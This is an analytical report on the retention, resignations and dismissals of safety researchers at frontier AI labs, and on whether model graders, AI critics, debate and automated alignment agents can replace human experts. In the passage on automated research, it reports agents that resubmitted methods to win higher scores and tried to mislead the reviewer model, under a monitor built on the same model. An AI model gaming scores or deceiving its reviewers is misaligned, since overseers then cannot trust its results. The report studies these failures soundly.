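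SignalFire took its data from LinkedIn profiles, so anyone who has left a company but not updated their profile still counts as an employee. Meta's figure covers the whole company, because LinkedIn doesn't list its AI division separately. SignalFire also invests in AI companies and uses the same data to help them recruit. Its report therefore also serves as advertising, though this gives SignalFire no obvious reason to favour Anthropic over DeepMind.

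The age of the figures matters more. Anthropic had fewer than 1,000 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 by September 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*. More than four in five employees had therefore been there for less than two years, so no two-year retention figure could cover them. SignalFire also counted a small group. If it had 200 people, chance could move the result by five or six percentage points either way. Anthropic's lead over DeepMind may be due to chance, but its lead over OpenAI is probably real.

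The figures on moves between labs are harder to interpret, because a bigger company has more people who can leave. If DeepMind had five times as many engineers as Anthropic, and the same share of engineers left each lab for the other, five would join Anthropic for every one who joined DeepMind. SignalFire acknowledges that DeepMind's size explains some of the imbalance but doesn't say how much.

### Newer figures

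SignalFire (2026) gives no new retention rates for the labs. It puts yearly attrition among engineers at 12 large technology companies at about 9%, but that figure includes long-serving staff, who usually leave less often than recent hires. Two months after publishing the 2025 report, SignalFire ranked companies by how many engineers joined for each one who left. Meta had the highest ratio among the big technology companies, with two joining for each departure. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had histories too short to assess properly.

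*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports more recent figures from the data company Zeki, which used public information to track 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. In 2025, Anthropic hired 22 for each one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. A quarter of those who left DeepMind in the last year of that period went to Anthropic.

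Fast growth inflates these ratios, but Zeki's growth rates allow a rough correction. Suppose each lab starts the year with 100 researchers. Anthropic grows by 152%, so it needs 152 more arrivals than departures. At 22 arrivals per departure, about seven people leave. OpenAI grows by 97% at 5.7 arrivals per departure, so about 21 leave. These estimates could easily be off by several people, because the growth rates are averages since 2022 and the ratios are for 2025 alone. Still, growth alone doesn't explain Anthropic's advantage over OpenAI.

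Zeki doesn't separate safety researchers from other employees either. If Anthropic lost an entire safety team of 50, its overall retention would fall by less than one percentage point. The public evidence on safety staff consists mostly of individual departures.

### The resignations and dismissals

In 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems more capable than people. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike complained that safety had come second to "shiny products" and went to Anthropic. Former OpenAI researchers then signed an open letter asking AI companies to stop using broad confidentiality agreements to silence critics, according to OODA Loop's *How calls for AI safety could wind up helping heavyweights like OpenAI* (2024). Several current employees signed anonymously because they feared reprisals.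 OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record.

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, resigned in February 2026. In his letter, quoted at length in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's AI safety lead Mrinank Sharma resigns*, he wrote that he had achieved what he wanted at Anthropic, including defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and in the company, how hard it was to let values govern actions. Landymore, in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, complains that the letter lacks specifics. The letter names no decision that Sharma opposed, so it is weak evidence that Anthropic had compromised on safety. Sharma planned to move back to Britain, write, and perhaps study poetry. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* lists three other recent departures from Anthropic,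 including one safety researcher, and all three seemed to be staying in or near the AI industry.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and left the AI industry altogether. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, rather than on safety. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote that neither was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the danger but believed they had to get there first (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Coxon thought the labs' safety work was too weak for the competitive pressure on it, but didn't call it fake.

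Two senior safety researchers at Anthropic publicly agreed with much of this and stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that employees worried more the more senior they were.

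Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The fullest account is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. OpenAI suspected the three had leaked details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some had used disappearing messages in chats with him. OpenAI said its investigation found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the three had described. It denied dismissing them for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints that statement in full.

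The three researchers give a different account, and all deny sharing confidential information. Korbak, whose job had included dealing with METR, wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) that OpenAI dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni had been urging companies not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. He says that OpenAI allowed him to discuss the idea with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets first. Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access to it nearly a year earlier, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the access itself wasn't the problem.

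OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell who is right. A lab has good reason to protect its designs, and Anthropic also withholds its own from METR. But if OpenAI didn't tell Korbak which conversation broke the rules, his colleagues can't know which conversations are safe. Korbak says they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise concerns. His account is second-hand, but such fear would harm oversight even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals.

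The three researchers also worried that OpenAI would use the episode as a pretext to abandon its outside auditors, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. OpenAI kept the auditors, but in November it gave them less access than it had promised.

Shaya Zarkesh, who had worked on reinforcement learning at Anthropic and then led a research infrastructure team, left around the end of August. He explained why in an open letter, *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), first published on 26 November and updated on 1 December. He wrote that he no longer felt confident the world was better off because Anthropic existed. He argued that the company justifies racing by distrusting its competitors, and so has an incentive to keep distrusting them. He also praised it for letting in outside evaluators, delaying its next large training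 run and moving many capabilities researchers to safety work.

### Reasons and destinations

| Person | Work | Reason given | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike | Safety, OpenAI | Products came before safety | Anthropic |
| Sharma | Safety, Anthropic | Aims achieved, pressure on values, other interests | Writing, perhaps a poetry degree |
| Zarkesh | Infrastructure, Anthropic | Doubts about Anthropic's effect on the world | Writing about the labs |
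| Coxon | Pretraining, Anthropic | Both labs are racing irresponsibly | Out of the AI industry |
| Korbak, Balesni, Wang | Safety, OpenAI | OpenAI: mishandled information. The researchers: safety advocacy | Not known |

Of the three people who left Anthropic, only Sharma did safety work. Leike's move took a leading safety researcher from OpenAI to Anthropic, so the field as a whole may have lost little. The October dismissals probably did more immediate damage to oversight than Coxon's resignation, although the resignation got more attention. Balesni and Korbak had led an influential paper on monitoring models' written reasoning, and outside investigators had relied on Korbak's help.

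These cases are not a fair sample of why people leave. Even if only 5% of Anthropic's 5,300 employees left in a year, that would be 265 people, and very few would publish a letter. Someone who leaves for more money or because she is tired has little reason to write one.

Safety researchers can also stop doing safety work without leaving AI, and this usually gets no attention. Lilian Weng led safety research at OpenAI before she co-founded the start-up Thinking Machines. In 2026 she left the start-up and reportedly rejoined OpenAI to work on AI that improves itself, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. A retention table would count a researcher who moved from safety to other work within the same company as retained.

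### Shares, exit terms and the flotation

Labs pay much of their staff's income in shares that employees earn, or "vest", over several years, commonly four. Suppose a researcher joins with a grant worth $1.2 million and its value rises fivefold to $6 million. If she leaves after two years, she keeps half and gives up the other $3 million, which may be many years of salary. A colleague who joined two years before her with the same grant has already earned all of it and gives up nothing by leaving.

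Other terms also discourage researchers from leaving. DeepMind reportedly bars some researchers from joining rivals for six to 12 months while continuing to pay them. This may inflate its 78% retention rate, both because it discourages moves and because people on paid leave may still list DeepMind as their employer. OpenAI has reportedly offered retention bonuses of more than $2 million, plus extra shares worth $20 million or more, to stop researchers from following Sutskever to his new company. A lab that pays this much can keep its researchers without convincing them that it is safe.

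Exit agreements affect what former employees say. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused would lose shares they had already earned. Sam Altman apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back earned shares, and the company released former employees from the promise. Anthropic had used similar clauses in some severance agreements. In July 2024 it said that it would stop using them and wouldn't enforce existing ones against people who raised safety concerns. Coxon and Zarkesh have since criticised Anthropic freely, but departures from before mid-2024 may look more amicable than they were.

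Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion. Hill.com, a marketplace for private shares, estimates that about 5,100 of Anthropic's 5,300 employees held shares worth more than $1 million, and nearly 600 held more than $100 million. Employees could sell only 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results. After that, most must set the number, price and date of each sale up to 60 days in advance, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*.

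The rules on when staff can sell shares probably won't keep many people at Anthropic. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* reports that the staggered release of shares covers former employees as well as current ones. A researcher therefore has to wait for the same dates whether she stays or leaves. Unvested shares give staff a stronger reason to stay. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper* reports that Andrew Benson, whom CNN interviewed about the windfall, said very few people had left and staff understood what they would give up by leaving.

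The IPO therefore gives the most freedom to the earliest employees, who have vested the most and whose shares have risen the most. They are also the hardest for a safety team to replace, since they know the systems best and train everyone else. Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* appeared on the day of the listing, but it is much too early to answer that question. If an exodus comes, it will more likely be in 2027, once employees have been able to sell a good part of their holdings.

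Safety researchers who stay may have a financial reason not to report problems. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and ended the next day at $88.30, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). A researcher whose shares were worth $10 million at the opening price would have lost about $2.1 million on paper. If she later finds a fault serious enough to delay a release, she may expect to lose a similar amount by reporting it. Most people would probably still report a clear danger. The money is more likely to affect close calls, where she can honestly tell herself that the evidence is ambiguous.

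Employees who plan to give their money away still have this incentive, because their charities receive more if the share price rises. Anthropic adds three shares for every one that longer-serving employees pledge to charity, up to half of their vested holdings. But wealth can also make people more independent. A researcher who has sold $3 million of stock can refuse to approve a test she thinks is inadequate without worrying about her mortgage, which makes her a better check on the company than a colleague with the same beliefs who has sold nothing.

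### Does the mission keep people?

The main evidence that safety-oriented labs keep their researchers comes from the summer of 2025, when Meta was making enormous offers to researchers at other labs. OODA Loop's *Anthropic's quiet edge in the AI talent war* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his employees were staying even though he had refused to match the offers. He thought matching them would be unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta hadn't approached. Leike chose Anthropic after falling out with OpenAI over safety. Coxon also joined for its reputation on safety, according to The State of AI.

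But those who turned Meta down kept shares in a company that was growing very fast, and staying has made many of them rich. In 2025 they could see the growth but couldn't be sure it would make them rich. SignalFire attributes Anthropic's success partly to autonomy, flexible work and Claude's popularity among developers. Axios also cites access to computing power, influence over what a lab builds, and the status of working on something that might change the world. A source told Axios that Amodei worries about recruits coming for the money.

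A safety mission isn't enough to keep staff, because OpenAI has one too and kept only 67%. If mission affects retention, it must do so through whether staff believe the company lives up to it. DeepMind is a parallel case that doesn't concern safety. Google tightened the lab's publication rules and organised it more closely around products, and its ratio of arrivals to departures fell. One former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab. People who join for a particular purpose may leave sooner than others when they think the company has dropped it.

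A mission can make retention less stable, because a researcher who joined for a lab's safety commitment has a particular reason to leave when the lab weakens it, unlike one who joined for the salary. Coxon had joined Anthropic only in 2026.

Labs could use their own records to test whether their mission keeps safety researchers from leaving. They could compare how long safety researchers stay with how long engineers stay, matching people who joined at the same time with similar grants of shares. If the mission matters, safety researchers should stay longer than engineers in ordinary years and leave faster after a decision such as Anthropic's in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards fell short. No lab is known to have published such a comparison.

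### Low turnover and dissent

Suppose two safety teams of 50 each lose five people in a year. The first team loses five at random, while the second loses five of the ten members most willing to oppose a release. Both teams have kept 90% of their people, but the second has lost half of its strongest critics and will lose the rest if the next year is the same. It might then look exceptionally stable, because everyone left is comfortable with how the company makes decisions.

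The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people who dislike what an organisation is doing can leave or complain, and that those who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so the organisation loses its best critics. High pay may stop such people from leaving, but it may also discourage them from complaining.

Some of Anthropic's internal critics have stayed and still speak openly. Hubinger and Marks said publicly that the company didn't know how to make superintelligence safe, and neither is known to have suffered for it. OpenAI also tolerated open criticism for a time. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and glad that he was allowed to say so. After the dismissals, a cautious employee may wonder how long OpenAI will keep allowing such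 criticism.

People can also talk themselves out of dissent. Zarkesh writes that he didn't recognise how far he had been rationalising until he left, because his intelligent, well-meaning colleagues shared his biases. His experience may not be typical, and people who leave have their own reasons to think they now see more clearly. But if he is right, a stable team of sincere researchers could gradually become worse at judging its own company.

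A better sign of healthy oversight would be a lab changing its plans after safety staff objected. Anthropic's delayed training run may be an example, though Zarkesh doesn't say who asked for the delay.

### Can staff discipline a lab by threatening to leave?

A lab that fears losing its researchers has a reason to take safety seriously even when customers and investors don't demand it. Frontier research depends on a small number of people who can find work elsewhere within days, and each resignation can unsettle those who stay. Replacing researchers who leave is slow, and a public resignation may also discourage recruits.

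Events in 2026 fit this argument without proving it. Wang guessed that 8–10% of all staff at frontier labs signed July's open letter about the pace of AI development. Amodei and Altman both endorsed "pacing" the frontier within about a week of Coxon's resignation. But politicians were also becoming interested, and METR had published its findings on the Hugging Face attack less than two weeks before Coxon resigned. He called the report a shock, so it may have influenced both him and the chief executives.

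A researcher's leverage over a lab probably depends on their job. Losing a researcher like Coxon directly hurts the lab because it may delay the next model, whereas losing a safety researcher may bring it forward because there is one fewer person to object. The most effective threat would therefore come from capabilities researchers who refused to work without adequate safety checks. A lab worried about losing people can also offer larger bonuses or impose stricter secrecy, neither of which makes a model safer.

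The clearest case of staff getting their way had little to do with safety. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, whose job was to hold the company to its mission, dismissed Altman. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned, and he was back within days. Many of them held shares whose value depended on the outcome.

Employees have a more formal version of this power at Anthropic. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses directors and is meant to protect the company's mission from commercial pressure. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. Employees who care about safety could help the founders do this if the trust stopped protecting the mission. But they could also help overrule a trust that wanted to delay a profitable model, when nearly all of them have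 more than $1 million that depends on the share price.

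## Can AI systems replace the experts whom labs cannot hire?

A lab that can't hire or keep enough experts can give some of their work to AI systems. A model can grade answers using an expert's rubric, help an expert find errors, or do safety research itself. How much expert time this saves depends mostly on how easily someone can tell when the model is wrong.

### Grading by an expert's rubric

Specialists often disagree about the same answer, so the fair test of a model grader is whether it agrees with a specialist as often as another specialist would. In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of law and finance problems, two experts and several models judged whether answers to 101 tasks met each line of a rubric. *LexRubric* (2026) similarly compares a model with three legal experts. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) tests a broader judgement, which of two research plans is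 better overall, with three experts for each of 100 samples. The table gives agreement as Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance).

| Task | Grader | Agreement with experts (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric lines, law and finance (*PRBench*) | Another expert | 0.59 |
| | GPT-4.1 | 0.61 |
| | o4-mini | 0.60 |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.54 |
| Rubric lines, law (*LexRubric*) | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.59 |
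| Better research plan (*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*) | Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.08 |
| | Majority of three models | 0.30 |

For single rubric lines in law and finance, then, a good model disagrees with an expert about as much as another expert does. That is still plenty of disagreement. In *LexRubric*, a kappa of 0.59 meant the same verdict on 79% of lines, compared with about 50% from guessing.

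Claude 4 Sonnet did little better than chance at choosing the better research plan. Models agreed with the experts more often on whether a plan met its stated requirements (78–84%) than on whether it was clearly executed (50–66%). This suggests that model graders do well on rubrics largely because an expert has already done the hard part of breaking a broad judgement into small questions.

The models in the research-plan study were also stricter than the experts. When experts found that a plan failed a rubric line, the models gave the same verdict 89–98% of the time, but they also failed plans that the experts passed. Strictness alone does not make a grader useful for safety testing, because a grader that failed every plan would catch 100% of the faults but could not identify the good plans.

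A model that applies a rubric perfectly also repeats the rubric's mistakes. Suppose one line gives 5 points for recommending the standard dose of magnesium along with potassium. This suits most patients, but failing kidneys clear magnesium poorly, just as they do potassium, so the standard dose can be dangerous for patients with kidney failure. If 1,000 of 10,000 test answers recommend it to such patients, the model gives all 1,000 the points.

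A careless grader that misgraded a random 10% of the answers would also make about 1,000 errors. If five such graders voted and their errors were independent, fewer than 100 wrong grades would remain. Voting would not fix the errors caused by the magnesium line, because all five graders would follow it.

Models can't easily repair such a rubric line by comparing their grades either. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had five models grade with the same rubrics, then had another model rewrite the parts they disagreed about most. On a set of text summaries, the graders' agreement with each other rose by 0.069 on a similar scale, but their agreement with expert ratings didn't detectably change. On HealthBench, OpenAI's medical test, the rewriting had no clear effect on either measure. The two pharmacists in the earlier example could split their rubric line because each knew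 a kind of patient that the other rarely saw, whereas a model rewriting a line for clarity has no such experience to draw on.

Subjective questions make the problem worse. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compares how five models and three people rated answers to questions about culture. On the quality of the answers, the models agreed with the people 88% as well as the people agreed with each other. On two rubrics that were more subjective, the figures were 58% and 66%.

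Experts therefore still have to write the rubric and grade a sample of answers to check the model. To measure an error rate of about 10% to within two percentage points, a pharmacist would need to grade about 860 of the 10,000 answers. At 15 minutes each and $169 an hour, the estimated cost of an average Mercor expert, this would cost roughly $36,000, compared with more than $420,000 to grade all 10,000. She should grade part of the sample without the rubric, or she may repeat the magnesium mistake herself. If the model misses a dangerous dose in only one answer in 1,000, there is a 42% chance that her sample will contain no such answer.

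### Helping an expert find errors

A model can also point out possible errors and leave the verdict to a person. In OpenAI's *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), people who were given a model's written criticisms of summaries found about 50% more flaws. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) tested the approach on computer code. The model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported problems that didn't exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone, with fewer false alarms.

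Debate is a more elaborate form of help, in which two debaters argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues found in 2022 that two rounds of written argument didn't help people answer hard reading questions. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had more success in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, where judges answered questions about a story they couldn't read. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between two people, and 74% after hearing from a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. When Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people without help.

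These results are encouraging, but the judges lacked information rather than skill. The debaters could quote the story, and any careful reader can understand a quotation. But when two models disagree about a drug interaction, a judge without medical training may not understand the evidence that would resolve the disagreement.

Later experiments used questions that people get wrong for other reasons. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people to judge claims about COVID-19. People were up to about 10 percentage points more accurate with a debate between two AI advisers than with a single adviser. Those who were initially sceptical of mainstream views gained less than others. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind found that people doing fact-checking relied too heavily on an AI assistant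 that showed them its verdict, explanation and confidence. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence.

DeepMind's finding matters for labs that want to save money, because the quickest way to use an assistant is to read its verdict and agree. An expert who does this signs off on the check without using her own judgement.

Used properly, AI assistance probably improves an expert's accuracy more than it saves her time. Suppose 10 of 100 answers contain a serious fault, and a pharmacist working alone finds six. With a model's criticisms of the answers, she finds nine but also has to reject 20 false alarms at five minutes each, which adds 100 minutes to her day. The check is much better, but it takes slightly more of her time. The lab also still needs test cases whose answers other experts already know.

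### Doing the research itself

If models could do the work of safety researchers, labs would have much less need to compete for them. The best evidence that models can do this work is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme. It covers ten faults, including deception, vulnerability to jailbreaks, and sycophancy, in which a model gives in to a user's mistaken belief.

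For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix a small open model. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. Once another model had approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the result, and the agent kept trying for up to 48 hours. A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The researchers combined several benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero.

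On all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The methods the researchers selected kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger.

As a human baseline, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience contributed 30 ideas on seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Model use cost about $4 an hour per agent, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

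Chen and colleagues are right not to treat this as a direct comparison. The people submitted one idea each time and couldn't revise it after seeing its results, whereas the agents could revise theirs repeatedly. On three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero without harming the model's general abilities, so the agents could beat the people on those faults with a very low score.

The agents also had more chances to get a high score by luck. Their result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, while people offered about four ideas per fault. Even if every idea were equally good and the scores differed only by chance, the best of 150 would land about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of four about one. Giving people the same 48 hours and the same feedback would be a much fairer test.

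The agents also did just as well when they chose their own starting point as when they started from one of the human ideas, which suggests that an experienced researcher's opening suggestion added little. But all the agents read a survey of published work, nearly all of which was presumably written by people. In a single trial on sycophancy, removing the survey cut the score from 29.4% to 20.7%.

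In a test closer to its own business, Anthropic also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, the early version reached 65% on an automated behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the version released after full alignment training. The audit covered only the same ten faults, so the full gap between the two versions could be larger than seven points.

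#### When there is no score to improve

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a much less favourable result with the same model, Opus 4.8. The researchers gave the agent the central questions of two research papers that were not yet public. For each question, it had six days, $3,000 for model use and further credits for experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions. They scored one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, and rejected both.

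The agent did all the engineering without help, but its judgement was poor. It tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets, then presented the weak negative results as findings. It gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half its model budget unspent. AI reviewers rejected its drafts over dozens of rounds and raised many of the objections that the authors later made, but the agent mostly responded by adding caveats. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent failed in nearly all the same ways.

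Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Stronger models have since come out, and the team plans to test some of them. Still, reviewers who had spent months on a question are unlikely to have missed a good answer to it, and both were confident in their verdicts.

Across the two studies, Opus 4.8 did well when a program could score each attempt and badly when someone had to judge whether the question was worth asking in that form. For the ten faults, people had already decided what to measure, built the benchmarks and checked them. Designing and checking benchmarks needs more human attention than it gets, because coding and mathematics benchmarks contained many errors even after experts had reviewed them. An agent that spends 48 hours improving its score on a faulty benchmark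 will find the fault and exploit it.

Some agents tried to exploit the scoring anyway. A monitoring model flagged 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4%) as cheating. In 26, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by luck, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its plans. None of the flagged attempts produced a method that the researchers reported. But the monitoring also relied on Opus 4.8, so the monitor may share the agents' blind spots, and some cheating may have gone undetected.

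*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated safety research could go wrong even if the agents are honest. Much of the work involves vague questions that people find hard to judge, so the results could look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor agents notice. The lab would then release a model it wrongly believed was safe. A polished paper with a subtle mistake would be more dangerous than the papers Kirgis's reviewers rejected, which were harmless because they were plainly bad.

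Such errors accumulate. If the case for releasing a model rests on ten research results, each with a 3% chance of a hidden error, there is a 26% chance that at least one is wrong. Finding the error takes a researcher at least as good as the ones the lab couldn't hire.

### Who has time to read it all?

Anthropic's study of its own workforce shows what happens to employees when AI produces more. Wilmers and colleagues combined personnel records, data on AI use, measures of output, surveys and 17 interviews. Two of the four researchers are Anthropic economists, and the others work at MIT and the software company Atlassian, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. Across the company, there were six agent hours for each employee hour in August 2026, but the ratio varied widely. In research departments it was 19 to one, Financial Express'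 *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports.

These ratios overstate how much useful work the agents do. iXBT's *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), a Russian report on the study, points out that the hours include time spent computing and using tools, regardless of how useful the result is. Software engineers submitted about five times as many code changes in May 2026 as in the previous December, but that count doesn't measure the quality of the code.

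The shortage of attention is easier to believe. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a person, and that the median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year before. If a researcher supervises 19 hours of agent work for every hour of her own and spends half her time checking it, she has about a minute and a half for each agent hour.

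The estimate that non-technical staff would need half their week to read everything the agents write is based on the average length of that output. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, observes that the study does not examine whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. An employee could reasonably ignore much of the output. But the parts that need oversight would take longer than the estimate allows, because checking a dose or a proof takes much longer than reading it.

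Staff have responded by building tools that show them what their agents are doing. This helps them choose what to read, as long as the tools don't hide the work that most needs checking.

### Where will future experts train?

Between January 2025 and June 2026, the share of junior people among Anthropic's new technical staff fell from 27% to 9%. Their share of all staff in technical departments fell from 21% to 14%. About a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software managers said they were hiring less because of AI.

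The fall from 27% to 9% is less drastic than it looks, because the company had tripled in size in a year. If technical hiring also tripled, the number of juniors hired stayed the same. The study also can't show that AI caused the change, since Anthropic was growing and reorganising at the same time. A fast-growing company may just want people who can start without training.

Evidence from elsewhere points in the same direction but is weak. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, reports few layoffs but reduced hiring. According to TechInformed, another Anthropic paper found a 14% drop in young people's hiring into occupations exposed to AI, compared with 2022. That result was barely statistically significant, and some of the young people who weren't hired may have stayed in their old jobs or gone back to study.

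Even so, the loss of junior posts could hurt oversight badly, because experts learn by doing routine work. A pharmacist who has reviewed thousands of ordinary prescriptions notices when a kidney result is missing. If a model reviews the ordinary prescriptions, her successor may see only the difficult ones and have far less experience to draw on. This will probably happen slowly in medicine, because hospitals still have to train pharmacists to treat patients. It could happen much faster among safety specialists, who have no licensing body that requires a minimum of practice.

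Juniors can get less informal teaching even where they still have jobs. Anthropic's *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025), a survey of 132 engineers and researchers with 53 interviews, found that people asked Claude questions they would once have asked a colleague. One senior engineer regretted that juniors came to her team less often for help. The juniors may get faster answers, but senior staff lose a chance to notice what the juniors haven't understood.

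A lab that stops hiring beginners won't notice the damage for years. If it takes five years to train a beginner to lead an evaluation, a lab that stops hiring them in 2026 will run short of leaders in 2031, and any beginners it hires then won't be ready until 2036. In the meantime it can hire leaders from other organisations, but only if those organisations kept training people. Anthropic monitors which jobs are at risk and moves staff to other roles, but it concedes in its report, as quoted in Mint's *AI automation reshapes recruitment as Anthropic sees entry-level hiring drop to 9%*, that protecting current employees does nothing for people it never hired.

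Labs could use some of the remaining human work to train junior experts. When a senior pharmacist grades her sample of 860 answers to check a model, a junior could grade the same answers independently and then discuss the differences with her. At $60 an hour, the junior's 215 hours would cost about $13,000. The lab would also get a second, independent opinion on each answer.

### Fewer experts, or harder questions?

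There is a good case that labs will need fewer experts. Models already grade answers against single rubric items about as consistently as specialists do, and an automated researcher costs a small fraction of what a human one does. Linguists and mathematicians who train models have also found that their questions stop being difficult for the models within months.

The opposing view is that experts will make fewer but harder judgements. Total demand for their time then depends on how fast the volume of AI work grows. Suppose experts now check every piece of it. If the volume grows sixfold and only a tenth still needs an expert, the number of checks falls by 40%. But if each remaining check takes four times as long, the experts' total hours more than double.

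So far, the total seems to be growing. Mercor's payouts rose during 2026, well after model graders had become common. xAI's pause in hiring specialists is weak evidence against this, since it was reportedly due in part to an overloaded personnel department. However, Mercor's growth may come more from demand for training data than from oversight, and it could reverse quickly once models no longer learn much from the experts it supplies.

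For oversight, the second view seems more likely to be right, at least for the next few years. Models can most easily take over work with a clear standard, such as applying a finished rubric, and labs can already hire plenty of people for that. Models are much less able to decide what a test should measure or notice that a convincing result is wrong. METR needs staff who can do this, and it had the money to hire but couldn't find enough suitable people. Automated research would give those staff more results to check.
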